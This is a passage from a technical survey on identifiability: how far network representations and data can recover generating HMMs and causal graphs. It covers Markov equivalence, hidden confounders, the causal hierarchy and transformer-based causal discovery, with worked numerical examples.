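The regression can't show which generator produced the data, however. If η is the belief state under one of the Mess3 generators described earlier, the belief state under an equivalent one is ηS. A regression that recovers η can recover ηS just as well by absorbing S into its weights. The transformer therefore fits the planted generator no better than it fits one that emits before moving, or any generator in between. The good fit does support a claim about predictive states, namely that the network separates pasts that have different futures and that the positions of their representations reflect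 how those futures are related. Shai and colleagues accept that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same process, and attribute the geometry to the distributions over futures, which are the same for all of them.

### Representations smaller than any hidden Markov model

Some processes have no finite HMM, although a few numbers are enough to summarise their past. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, use *generalized* HMMs, which calculate string probabilities with the same matrix product but allow negative entries in the matrices, provided that no string gets a negative probability. One of their processes, Bloch Walk, can come from repeated measurements of a single qubit, but a classical HMM would need infinitely many states to generate it. Another, the Moon process, has no finite classical or quantum generator,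 but has a three-dimensional generalized HMM.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on these processes and repeated the regression. They compared the angles between belief states with the angles between the networks' representations of them, and found an R² of at least 0.99 for the low-dimensional models. For classical approximations that remember only the last three symbols, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 on Bloch Walk and 0.36 on Moon. The close fit to the exact model, which untrained networks did not show, is better evidence than this gap, because the approximations describe slightly different processes.

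The networks themselves are classical and store ordinary real numbers, which need not be probabilities of hidden states. But an extractor that has to output a finite HMM will be wrong about these processes, however well it reads the activations. An extractor that output a qubit would be claiming too much, because the geometry is unique only up to a linear transformation and other mechanisms could produce the same data. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) shows how to compare classical, quantum and more general models by converting them all to a canonical generalized HMM, so an experimenter can check whether two different-looking answers describe the same process.

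### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A network could also seem to reveal how many parts the generator has. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. Linear readouts recovered each agent's correct belief state separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the representation of one agent's belief with one from a different sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. So the network appears to use these representations, although such edits did not work for every process they tried.

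Keeping the beliefs separate saves space because their dimensions add instead of multiplying. If two agents each have three hidden states and one agent chooses among three actions, a joint belief state can require up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 numbers, while two separate belief states require at most 10 in total.

This saving favors separate beliefs in a network whether or not two agents produced the data. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can arise from two agents in a feedback loop, and that a single HMM can generate the joint output of two such agents. Training data generated by that single HMM would have the same distribution, so the transformer would be just as likely to develop two separate sets of beliefs.

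## Different causal graphs for the same observations

Mistaking one grammar for another with the same string distribution never leads to a wrong prediction about strings. Choosing the wrong causal model can do more harm because, as in the preschool example, models that give the same distribution over observations can still predict different effects of an intervention.

In an invented survey, X is whether a person exercises regularly and Y is whether they sleep well. The planted model has the arrow X → Y. In it, 40% of people exercise, and 90% of those sleep well, against 20% of the rest. This gives the joint probabilities:

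| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| X = 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

We can build a rival model with the arrow Y → X from the columns of the table. The first column adds up to 0.48, so 48% of people sleep well. Of these, 75% exercise (0.36 / 0.48), compared with about 7.7% of the people who sleep badly (0.04 / 0.52). A generator that draws Y first and then draws X with these probabilities reproduces the table exactly. The same steps work for any table of two variables, because P(X) · P(Y | X) and P(Y) · P(X | Y) both equal the joint probability P(X, Y).

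Now suppose a campaign gets everyone to exercise, which is the intervention do(X = 1). Under X → Y, 90% of people then sleep well. Under Y → X, exercise has no effect on sleep, so the share stays at 48%. If the true graph is Y → X but an extractor reports X → Y, anyone who relies on that graph will overestimate the campaign's effect by 42 percentage points.

### Chains, forks and colliders

With three or more variables, observations can rule out some graphs, because a missing arrow can produce a *conditional independence* in the data. X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X does not change the probability of Y. Two DAGs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independences.

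The paths between two variables determine which conditional independencies a graph implies for them. A path can follow arrows in either direction. A variable is a *collider* on a path if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given that set.

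There are four ways to connect X and Y through Z with two arrows:

| Graph | X and Y | X and Y given Z |
|---|---|---|
| Chain X → Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| Chain X ← Z ← Y | dependent | independent |
| Fork X ← Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| Collider X → Z ← Y | independent | dependent |

Unlike in the other graphs, X and Y in the collider are independent until Z is known. Let X be whether it rained last night, Y whether the sprinkler ran, and Z whether the lawn is wet. If the sprinkler runs on a timer, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict whether the sprinkler ran. But if the lawn is wet and it didn't rain, the sprinkler probably ran.

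Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between non-adjacent parents. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) states the theorem in this form. Both chains and the fork therefore belong to one class, so observers cannot tell them apart, while the collider is alone in its class.

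A collider helps distinguish between graphs only if no arrow joins its two parents. In the preschool example from the first section, family status and preschool both have arrows into graduation, but another arrow joins family status to preschool. The two are dependent whether or not we know graduation, so we can't detect the collider from observations. All six ways of directing the three arrows without a cycle are equivalent.

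Graphs in the same class can still imply different effects for the same intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues gives an example in which X is a fair coin toss, Z copies X with some errors, and Y copies Z with some errors. With error rates of 10% and 20%, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. In the reversed chain, Y is the fair coin toss, Z copies Y with 20% errors, and X copies Z with 10% errors. This chain has the same joint distribution, but setting X leaves the probability that Y equals 1 at 0.5.

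### Compelled edges

Arrows that point the same way in every member of a class are called *compelled edges*. Both arrows of the rain and sprinkler graph are compelled, since reversing either would remove the collider. An arrow can also be compelled without being part of a collider. Suppose we add a variable W for whether the garden path is slippery, and an arrow Z → W from the wet lawn. Reversing this arrow would make Z a collider between W and rain, which are not adjacent, so the new graph would imply different independences. An arrow may also be compelled because reversing it would create a cycle.

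A *completed partially directed acyclic graph* (CPDAG) represents a whole Markov equivalence class as a single graph. Compelled edges appear as arrows and all other edges as plain lines. Gillispie and Perlman call it the essential graph, which is another common name. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same CPDAG, so the CPDAG is a canonical form, like the minimal automaton for a regular language.

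The plain lines can't all be directed independently. The class of the two chains and the fork has the CPDAG X – Z – Y, and one of the four ways of directing its lines would create a collider. In 1995, David Chickering published the rule that an arrow from v to w can be reversed on its own, without leaving the class, if and only if w has the same parents as v, apart from v itself. In the chain X → Z → Y, the first arrow meets this condition and the second doesn't, because Z has a parent that Y lacks. The second arrow still isn't compelled, because reversing both arrows gives another member of the class.

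### How many graphs share a class

Three variables allow 25 DAGs, which fall into 11 classes:

| Edges | Classes | DAGs in each class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two, forming a collider | 3 | 1 |
| Two, forming a chain or fork | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | 6 |

Four variables allow 543 DAGs in 185 classes. With more variables, the size of a class depends heavily on the shape of the graph. A chain of n variables belongs to a class of n DAGs, because a chain without colliders has all its arrows pointing away from one variable, which can be any of the n. A complete graph, in which every pair of variables is adjacent, belongs to a class of n! DAGs. It has no non-adjacent parents, so every ordering of the variables gives an equivalent DAG. With ten variables, the chain's class has 10 members and the complete graph's class has 3,628,800.

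Gillispie and Perlman used a computer to count the Markov equivalence classes for up to ten variables. At ten, the ratio of classes to DAGs was 0.268, or an average of 3.73 DAGs per class. They expected the ratio to level off at about 0.267, or 3.75 DAGs per class. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that the ratio approaches a positive constant. They quote simulations with an average nearer 3.94, although the exact counts seem to be levelling off below that.

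The same ratio is the highest expected accuracy in identifying the true DAG on a testbed that uses every DAG equally often, if the data never make one member of a class more likely than another. This limit is 44% for three variables, 34% for four and 27% for ten.

The average of under four members gives every class the same weight, but a DAG picked at random is more likely to come from a large class. With three variables, the average class has 2.3 members, while the class of a randomly chosen DAG has 3.2 on average. Schmid and Sly proved that this second average also stays bounded as the number of variables grows, and that a fixed share of DAGs, about 7% in simulations, are alone in their class.

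The other choice is to count all DAGs equally, and most DAGs are dense. With ten variables, the median class has 25 of the 45 possible edges. Dense graphs that are not complete tend to contain many colliders, which fix the direction of most of the graph's arrows. Schmid and Sly show that the number of edges that are not part of any such collider does not keep growing as variables are added.

Causal graphs that people draw are usually sparser. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that the Markov equivalence classes of sparse random DAGs are very large. If each variable has a constant number of neighbours on average, the size of the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

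Their proof uses variables whose only parent has no parents of its own. The arrow from that parent to the variable passes Chickering's test. If there are m of these arrows and no two share a variable, each can point either way independently, which gives at least 2ᵐ equivalent graphs. For example, ten variables in five separate pairs give a class of 32 graphs.

The theorem describes growth as the number of variables increases, and the constants in its proof are so small that the bound becomes substantial only with millions of variables. Jahn and colleagues therefore call for numerical studies of small graphs. For a testbed with ten or twenty variables, the experimenter should compute the planted graph's equivalence class instead of relying on either average.

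### Markov equivalence and the full distribution

Markov equivalence compares graphs only by the independences they imply. As with grammars, a testbed should compare graphs by the distributions they can produce. Two graphs are distributionally equivalent for a given family of mechanisms if each can produce every distribution the other can.

For two important families, this is the same as Markov equivalence. In the *unrestricted discrete* family, variables have finitely many values and the conditional probabilities can be any numbers. A distribution fits a DAG if and only if it satisfies every independence the DAG implies, so Markov equivalent DAGs fit exactly the same distributions.

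The same is true of the *linear-Gaussian* family, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus bell-shaped noise. Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is 0.6 times X plus noise with mean 0 and variance 0.64. Then Y also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation is 0.6. A second model, in which Y has mean 0 and variance 1 and X is 0.6 times Y plus the same kind of noise, gives the same means, variances and correlation. These determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so the two models have the same distribution. But setting X to 1 raises the average of Y to 0.6 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

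Identifying even the Markov equivalence class from a particular dataset requires one more condition. A complete graph can fit any discrete distribution if some of its arrows are allowed to have no effect, so fit alone never rules it out. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that the distribution has no conditional independences except those that the graph implies. If the planted model and all candidates are faithful, the independences in the data determine the class.

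Two fair coins show how faithfulness can fail. Let X and Y be the tosses and let Z be 1 when they match. The graph is X → Z ← Y, but Z is independent of X, because a match is equally likely whether X came up heads or tails. Any two of the three variables are independent, and any two determine the third. The data therefore fit a graph with the collider at X or at Y just as well, even though these graphs join different pairs of variables and are not Markov equivalent. If each coin instead comes up heads 60% of the time, Z is no longer independent of X, because a match has probability 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails.

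*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reports that, for any fixed graph, the parameters that violate faithfulness have measure zero. But as with grammars, an experimenter who writes the parameters by hand may choose an exception, such as these fair coins. Parameters that nearly violate faithfulness also cause trouble, since a finite sample may not show a very weak dependence.

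Markov equivalent graphs may not be distributionally equivalent when the family of mechanisms is more restricted. For example, X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent because neither implies any independences. But if mechanisms must be linear and the noise is not Gaussian, a model with one arrow generally cannot reproduce the distribution of a model with the other. The same is true of some nonlinear families, and of the linear-Gaussian family if all noise terms must have equal variance.

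In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) tested whether these limits apply to a neural network. They trained a transformer on 15,000 synthetic datasets, each containing 1,500 observations of two variables and labelled with the correct direction of the arrow. They rescaled the variables to equal variance so that scale could not reveal the direction. On new datasets from the families it had trained on, the transformer usually made few errors if the family was identifiable, but it did no better than chance on linear-Gaussian data.

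They also used two models from different families that have exactly the same joint distribution, a linear one with the arrow X → Y and a nonlinear one with the arrow Y → X. A network trained on data from only one of the models learned to give that model's direction and scored well on new data from the same model. A network trained on equal amounts of data from both did no better than chance. Since the data from the two models are indistinguishable, the first network's score reflects which model the experimenters chose to generate the data. The causal direction is identifiable within each family alone, but it is ambiguous for these two models when both families are possible.

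### Hidden common causes

So far, every common cause has been among the observed variables. If common causes can be hidden, more graphs fit. In the survey, exercise and sleep might not affect each other, and a hidden variable, such as job stress, could affect both. This can reproduce the table exactly if the hidden variable has four values, one for each cell, and determines both X and Y.

The three explanations differ in their predictions for two interventions:

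| Explanation | P(Y = 1) after do(X = 1) | P(X = 1) after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Y → X | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Hidden common cause only | 0.48 | 0.40 |

A hidden cause can also act alongside the arrow X → Y, and then the table hardly constrains the effect of exercise. The campaign changes nothing for the 40% of the population who already exercise, made up of the 36% who sleep well and the 4% who don't. The other 60% don't exercise, and the table doesn't show how they would sleep if they did. The share who sleep well after the campaign could therefore be anything from 36% to 96%.

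A hidden cause can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which some patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if every patient took it, 25% would survive, and if none did, 40% would.

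In larger graphs, hidden causes can make it unclear which variables are adjacent. Suppose a lottery decides who is offered a preschool place, the offer affects attendance, and attendance affects graduation. Unobserved family background affects both attendance and graduation. The lottery and graduation are dependent through attendance. They are also dependent given attendance, because attendance is a collider between the lottery and family background. Adding a direct arrow from the lottery to graduation would therefore remove no independence, so the graphs with and without it are Markov equivalent. Tests of conditional independence cannot distinguish such graphs, although other features of the distribution sometimes can.

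Jahn and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is common. They draw a DAG uniformly at random and then toss a coin for each pair of variables to decide whether the pair has a hidden common cause. The average size of the resulting class grows exponentially with the square of the number of variables, whereas it stays bounded without hidden causes. Feedback loops also enlarge the class. A cycle of three or more variables can run in the opposite direction without changing any independence, provided the arrows entering it move to different variables.

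In a testbed, the experimenter knows whether the planted model has hidden causes. The experimenter should state in the task whether the extractor may assume there are none, because this assumption makes a large difference to how much of the causal graph can be recovered at best.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A DAG with probabilities predicts the results of interventions, but it is not enough to answer *counterfactual* questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case under different circumstances. An example is whether a patient who recovered after taking a drug would have recovered without it. Answering such questions requires a *structural causal model*, which gives each observed variable as a function of its parents and some unobserved background variables, along with a probability distribution for the background variables.

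Pearl's *causal hierarchy* sorts causal questions into three layers, which he calls seeing (the probabilities of what one observes), doing (the results of interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals). A structural causal model determines the answers in all three layers. The question is how much about each layer can be inferred from the answers in the one before it.

A strong effect may not show at all in observational data. In another model by Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery are independent, and each happens half of the time. But a hidden factor makes the patients whom the treatment would help less likely to get it, and treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

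Experiments can hide effects in a similar way. Suppose that in one model, half of the patients survive whether or not they take a drug, and the other half die either way. In a second model, half survive only if they take the drug, and half survive only if they don't. In both models, a randomised trial finds that 50% survive in each group. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first model, and would have survived without the drug in the second. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that nobody can rerun the trial on the same patients to see what happens without the treatment. An experimenter who plants a structural causal model therefore can't expect an extractor to recover that model's functions, even if the training data include every possible intervention.

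Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are typical, a result called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. A layer *collapses* to a lower one for a given model if every model that agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. The models in which any layer collapses have measure zero under any smooth distribution over models. In this sense, observations almost never settle all interventional questions, and interventions almost never settle all counterfactual ones.

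Every model has a rival with the same observations and different interventional results, so the word "almost" is unnecessary for the step from observations to interventions. If any variables are dependent, all of the dependence can come from a hidden common cause in the rival, as in the survey. If they are all independent, the rival can contain an effect that doesn't show in the observations, as in the example where the treatment misses the patients it would help.

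Experiments can sometimes determine counterfactuals. If X is a coin toss and Y always equals X, experiments show that Y copies X in every case, which settles every counterfactual too. Adding randomness usually removes this exception. In the model where the drug makes no difference, half the patients survive either way and half die either way. Suppose instead that 5% of patients survive only with the drug and another 5% only without it, and that these patients come equally from the two groups. The survival rate stays at 50% in both arms of the trial, but the counterfactual answers change.

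Ibeling and Icard strengthen this part of the theorem by showing that the exceptions are also negligible in a topological sense. This implies that no statistical test could confirm that a model is an exception, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. Knowing the time order of the variables does not help. An assumption that would let people derive arbitrary counterfactuals from experiments therefore needs support from outside the data.

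*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes an exception for language models. It argues that all three layers give the same probabilities for a model's output if one conditions only on the root of the causal graph, which has no parents. The result applies to the causal structure of the language model itself and doesn't extend to the process that produced the training data, so an extractor can't use it to get around the theorem.

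The theorem is consistent with the finding that about 7% of DAGs are alone in their class, because it compares each model with all others over the same observed variables, including those with hidden common causes. Assuming that there are no hidden causes leaves fewer models to compare. If the planted DAG is also alone in its class and faithfulness holds, the observations determine the graph, and the graph and observations together determine the result of every intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since many of the field's main results show which assumptions make it possible.

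## What makes a causal graph recoverable

Markov equivalent graphs join the same pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of some arrows. Someone who knows the causal order, a list in which every cause comes before its effects, can therefore direct every arrow. For example, the class X – Z – Y contains two chains and a fork, but if the order is X, Z, Y, only the chain X → Z → Y remains. For a complete graph on ten variables, the order reduces the class from 3,628,800 members to one. Which variables are adjacent must still be learned from the data, and this is possible if faithfulness holds.

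The transformer studies in the first section used sequences that put causes before effects, so the extractor only had to find out which arrows existed.

### What the proofs about transformers assume

Nichani and colleagues proved their result for graphs in which each position has at most one parent. At every position with a parent, the same rule generates the symbol from the parent's symbol. The graph stays fixed throughout training, but each sequence gets a new rule. To predict the symbol that follows the last one, the network must estimate the rule from the sequence itself, which it can do by pairing each symbol with its parent. If every position had its own rule, these pairs would not help with the prediction, so learning the graph would not improve the network's predictions.

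The proof relies on each position being more closely associated with its parent than with any other earlier position. Suppose each position holds one of two symbols and copies its parent's symbol with a 10% chance of error. A position then agrees with its parent 90% of the time, but with its grandparent, or with another child of the same parent, only 82% of the time. The gradient that trains the first attention layer measures these associations, so the largest weights end up between each position and its parent. A position is just as closely associated with its own children, so the network picks out the parent only because it can't attend to later positions.

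In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to several parents per position, using a separate set of attention weights, called a head, for each parent. With an ordinary measure of association, all the heads converged on the same parent, so they gave each head its own score, based on how a position depends on one particular parent when the others are averaged out. Their proof assumes that these dependences differ from parent to parent, that every symbol is possible after every combination of parents, and that accurate estimates of the scores are available.

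Training in this study moves each head's attention to the earlier position with the highest score. The scores come from outside the network, which doesn't learn to predict symbols. In an experiment with ten positions, most of which had two parents, the heads recovered the planted graph both when the researchers estimated the scores from samples and when they used the exact values, which depend on the planted generator. With the exact values, the generator influenced the weights by a route other than the training data. The experiment confirms that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence about what a model would learn from the sequences alone.

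### Arrows in a time series

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* covers a more practical case, in which several variables change over time and the arrows run from past values to present ones. Its theorem needs four main assumptions:

- **Conditional exogeneity:** hidden processes may exist, but once a variable's parents are known, they must not make it depend on other past values.
- **No instantaneous effects:** every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
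- **Lag coverage:** the model sees far enough back to include every parent.
- **Faithfulness:** no effects cancel out exactly.

The *score gradient energy* tests whether a past value is a parent of a variable's next value. To compute it, we differentiate the log-probability of the next value, given the whole past, with respect to that past value, then square the derivative and average it over the data. By the theorem, the energy is positive if the past value is a parent and zero if it isn't. Suppose the next value of X is 0.8 times its last value, plus 0.5 times the value of W two steps ago, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The energies are 0.8² = 0.64 for the last value of X, 0.5² = 0.25 for W two steps ago, and zero for W one step ago.

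The proof starts with a past value that isn't a parent of the next value. The rest of the past then includes all the parents, so changing that value doesn't change the next value's probability, and the derivative is zero. Conversely, if the derivative is zero everywhere, the next value doesn't depend on that past value once the rest of the past is known. An arrow between the two would create such a dependence unless its effect cancelled out, which faithfulness rules out, so the past value isn't a parent.

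This argument applies to any model that fits the conditional probabilities well enough, even though the paper's title refers to transformers. In the paper's tests, a convolutional network did about as well as the transformer in many settings, and a simple two-layer network beat the transformer on two of three benchmarks based on real measurements.

The main experiments used a simulator without instantaneous effects, in which each variable had three parents on average. The researchers trained small transformers on samples of 50,000 to a million, estimated how strongly each past value influenced each prediction, and kept a fixed number of the strongest influences per variable. F1 scores, where 1 means perfect recovery, depended mainly on whether the effects were linear:

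| Variables | Linear: transformer | Linear: best older method | Nonlinear: transformer | Nonlinear: best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The transformer had no advantage over older methods on linear data. It did better than them on nonlinear data but still missed more than a third of the true arrows. The graph is identifiable in both cases, so the equivalence class can't be the reason for the misses. The researchers found that the transformer needs a lot of data to learn nonlinear effects, and its scores improved with larger samples.

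The researchers also tested the effect of hiding some variables. With ten hidden variables, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.60. The paper attributes this drop to false links that the hidden variables create, but the published figures suggest that the scoring rule is responsible. The transformer found every true arrow in all of these tests. Its precision and error counts imply that the procedure always returned about 30 arrows, three for each of ten observed variables, while the number of true arrows fell from about 27 to about 13. When at most 13 of 30 returned arrows can be right, F1 can't be much above 0.6. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much harm hidden causes do.

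### When effects come before causes

Token order can also mislead an extractor. In the collider X → Z ← Y from the previous section, rain (X) and the sprinkler (Y) both wet the lawn (Z). Suppose each occurs on half of all nights, independently of the other, and either one is enough to wet the lawn.

If the training data list the variables in the order X, Y, Z, a model needs only the two planted arrows. Rain doesn't help it to predict the sprinkler, and it predicts the lawn from both. But if the order is Z, X, Y, the best predictions are:

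- The lawn is wet with probability 3/4.
- If the lawn is wet, it rained with probability 2/3. If the lawn is dry, it didn't rain.
- If the lawn is wet and it rained, the sprinkler ran with probability 1/2. If the lawn is wet and it didn't rain, the sprinkler certainly ran. If the lawn is dry, it didn't run.

Each prediction now uses every earlier variable. An extractor that draws an arrow from each token to the predictions it influences will return Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. All three are wrong, since two point backwards and the third joins variables with no causal connection.

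The collider is alone in its equivalence class, so the data identify it, and a better extractor could recover it from the same model. Multiplying the model's probabilities gives 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 for a night with both rain and the sprinkler. This equals the product of their separate probabilities, so the two are independent, which rules out every graph that joins them. The mistake is treating the order of prediction as the order of causation. Ordinary text often mentions an effect before its cause, so token order doesn't reliably show causal order there either.

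### Restricting the mechanisms

When the causal order is unknown, assumptions about how effects depend on their causes can sometimes determine which way the arrows point. An *additive noise model* has the form Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X. If f is linear and both X and N are Gaussian, a model with the arrow reversed fits equally well. The *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model* (LiNGAM) keeps f linear but requires non-Gaussian noise, which is enough to identify the graph.

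A small example shows why. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let N be another such coin toss, and let Y = X + N. A reversed model would need the form X = bY + M, with M independent of Y. M must at least be uncorrelated with Y, which forces b to be 1/2. The values of M are then:

| Y | Probability | X | M = X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

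M is zero when Y is 2 or −2 and never zero when Y is 0, so M depends on Y and the reversed model fails. The reversed model succeeds in the Gaussian case because two jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. With nonlinear functions, the reversed model also fails, apart from rare exceptions, even when the noise is Gaussian.

Linear-Gaussian models become identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y is 0.6 times X plus noise with variance 1, so Y has variance 1.36. In the reversed model, the noise variance would be 1.36 for Y and about 0.74 for X, which breaks the assumption. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) uses the related fact that, under equal variances, the true graph has the smallest total squared prediction error of any acyclic graph. Here the total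 is 1 + 1 = 2 for the true graph and about 1.36 + 0.74 = 2.10 for the reversed one.

This assumption depends on the units of measurement. If someone recorded Y on a scale half as large, the totals would be 1.25 for the true graph and 1.08 for the reversed one, so the same method would give the wrong direction. Rescaling all variables to equal variance, as Montagna and colleagues did, removes the clue.

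Roy and Karmakar set the weights of a transformer by hand so that each pass carries out one step of a standard search for this best-fitting graph. On synthetic data and seven published network structures, the transformer returned the same graphs as the standard search, including its mistakes. A transformer can therefore run a causal discovery algorithm perfectly and still return the wrong graph. The attention models they trained in the ordinary way did not reliably learn even one step.

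Training a network on labelled synthetic datasets moves the assumptions about mechanisms into the training set, although some researchers hoped it would reduce the need for explicit assumptions. When Montagna and colleagues tested this approach, a transformer trained on one kind of mechanism, such as linear effects, did about as well as a coin toss on the kinds it had not seen. Changing only the noise distribution also made results unreliable.

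Training on a mixture of mechanisms reduced the error rate on linear and nonlinear data from about 50% to about 20%. Training on several noise distributions reduced it to below 10% in most cases. A broader training set can include pairs of models with the same distribution, like the pair on which the transformer dropped to chance, but Montagna and colleagues argue that such pairs are rare. Within a broad family that includes linear effects, nonlinear effects and some effects that are distorted further, the distributions that fit both causal directions fill a negligible part of the space of all distributions. Their argument covers two variables at a time, and a transformer can still fail on a pair that an experimenter deliberately chose.

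### How many experiments suffice

Interventions can identify a graph without such restrictions on its mechanisms. Two DAGs are *interventionally equivalent* for a set of experiments if they can produce the same distributions both in passive observation and in each experiment. The equivalence class therefore depends on which variables the experimenter sets.

In the class X – Z – Y, randomising Z identifies the graph in one experiment. If only Y responds, the graph is X → Z → Y. If only X responds, it is X ← Z ← Y, and if both respond, it is the fork X ← Z → Y. Randomising X identifies the graph only if Z responds. If Z doesn't respond, the arrow points from Z to X, but the arrow between Z and Y could still point either way, so the fork and the chain X ← Z ← Y are interventionally equivalent for this experiment.

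If there are no hidden common causes and faithfulness holds in the experimental data as well, an experiment determines the direction of every arrow between a variable that it randomises and an adjacent variable that it doesn't. The second variable responds if and only if the arrow points towards it. An experimenter who can randomise several variables at once needs few experiments. For example, ten variables can be numbered from 0 to 9, with each number written as four binary digits. The first experiment randomises all the variables whose first digit is 1, the second all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. Four experiments are therefore enough to direct every arrow, even in a complete graph. For n variables, the number is log₂ n, rounded up.

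Experiments that randomise one variable at a time are less efficient. With ten variables, nine experiments are always enough, but eight may not be. Eight are not enough if the graph is complete and the two variables that no experiment randomises are next to each other in the causal order, because reversing the arrow between them would change neither the observations nor the experimental results.

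These counts assume that each experiment yields unlimited data and that the observations show which variables are adjacent. Hidden common causes can make adjacency impossible to determine from the observations. Randomising X then still shows whether X affects Y, but not whether the effect is direct.

### Interventional evidence that a model doesn't use

A model can fail to use evidence that would settle the question. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, a single-author preprint, Xun (2026) trained transformers with 25.7 million parameters on small artificial worlds, each with its own causal model. Each input was four records from one world, followed by a question about the value of Y after an intervention on X. The model's answers for several values of X show whether it predicts that Y will rise or fall with X. The test therefore concerns the sign of X's effect on Y, and every test world includes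 the arrow from X to Y.

Xun chose 50 test worlds in which a hidden common cause makes X and Y negatively correlated although X has a positive effect on Y. The models had the same training recipe but saw different kinds of records:

| Records in the input | Right sign | Almost no effect | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
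| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

A hidden common cause can reverse the apparent sign of an effect, so the result for observations alone is not a failure of learning. Following the correlation may be a sensible guess in most worlds, but Xun selected the test worlds so that it would always be wrong. For the same reason, it's not surprising that raising the share of interventional questions in training from none to all did not improve accuracy when the input contained only observations.

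The mixed records are more informative. They include interventions on X, which reveal the sign apart from noise, yet the model got the sign right in only 18 worlds. When Xun removed the observations from the input without retraining the model, it got seven out of nine worlds right. The model had learned to use interventional records but relied on the misleading correlation when observations were present. The counts barely changed with new random seeds.

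Noise explains some of the remaining errors. Xun calculated that even a perfect reader of four interventional records would get the sign wrong 26% of the time. Averaging the answers over eight sets of records, as in the main tests, reduces this to 9%. Four wrong signs in 50 worlds is therefore about what noise alone would produce.

But the score of 41 may overstate the model's ability. X has a positive effect in all 50 worlds, so a model that always predicted a positive effect would have scored 50. Xun found a bias toward positive answers when testing the models on a separate benchmark of causal questions. A larger model with about a billion parameters, using only interventional records, got 14 worlds right and predicted almost no effect in 33.

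### What an agent's decisions reveal

So far the extractor has looked for the graph in a model trained to predict. Richens and Everitt (2024) instead consider an agent that makes good decisions in many altered versions of its environment, and they prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that these decisions determine the causal graph.

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a person in the previous section's survey of exercise and sleep sleeps well, without knowing whether that person exercises. The agent then learns that a campaign has gotten everyone to exercise. If exercise improves sleep, 90% of people now sleep well and the best guess is "well". If sleep affects exercise instead, only 48% sleep well and the best guess is "badly". Someone who knows that the agent guesses optimally can therefore infer the direction of the causal arrow from its answer.

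Mixing two interventions also reveals the probabilities. Suppose the campaign reaches a share q of the population and loud noise keeps everyone else awake. If exercise improves sleep, a share 0.9q of the population sleeps well, so the best guess changes from "badly" to "well" when q reaches about 0.556. An observer who doesn't know the 90% figure can calculate it by dividing 0.5 by the value of q at which the guess changes.

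The general proof uses many such switching points to recover the graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence how well the agent does. The agent must choose optimally after every *local* intervention, which changes a variable's value without reference to any other variable, and after every random mixture of such interventions. This includes interventions on variables the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered probabilities are approximate and weak arrows may be missing. For small losses, the errors grow in proportion to the loss. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

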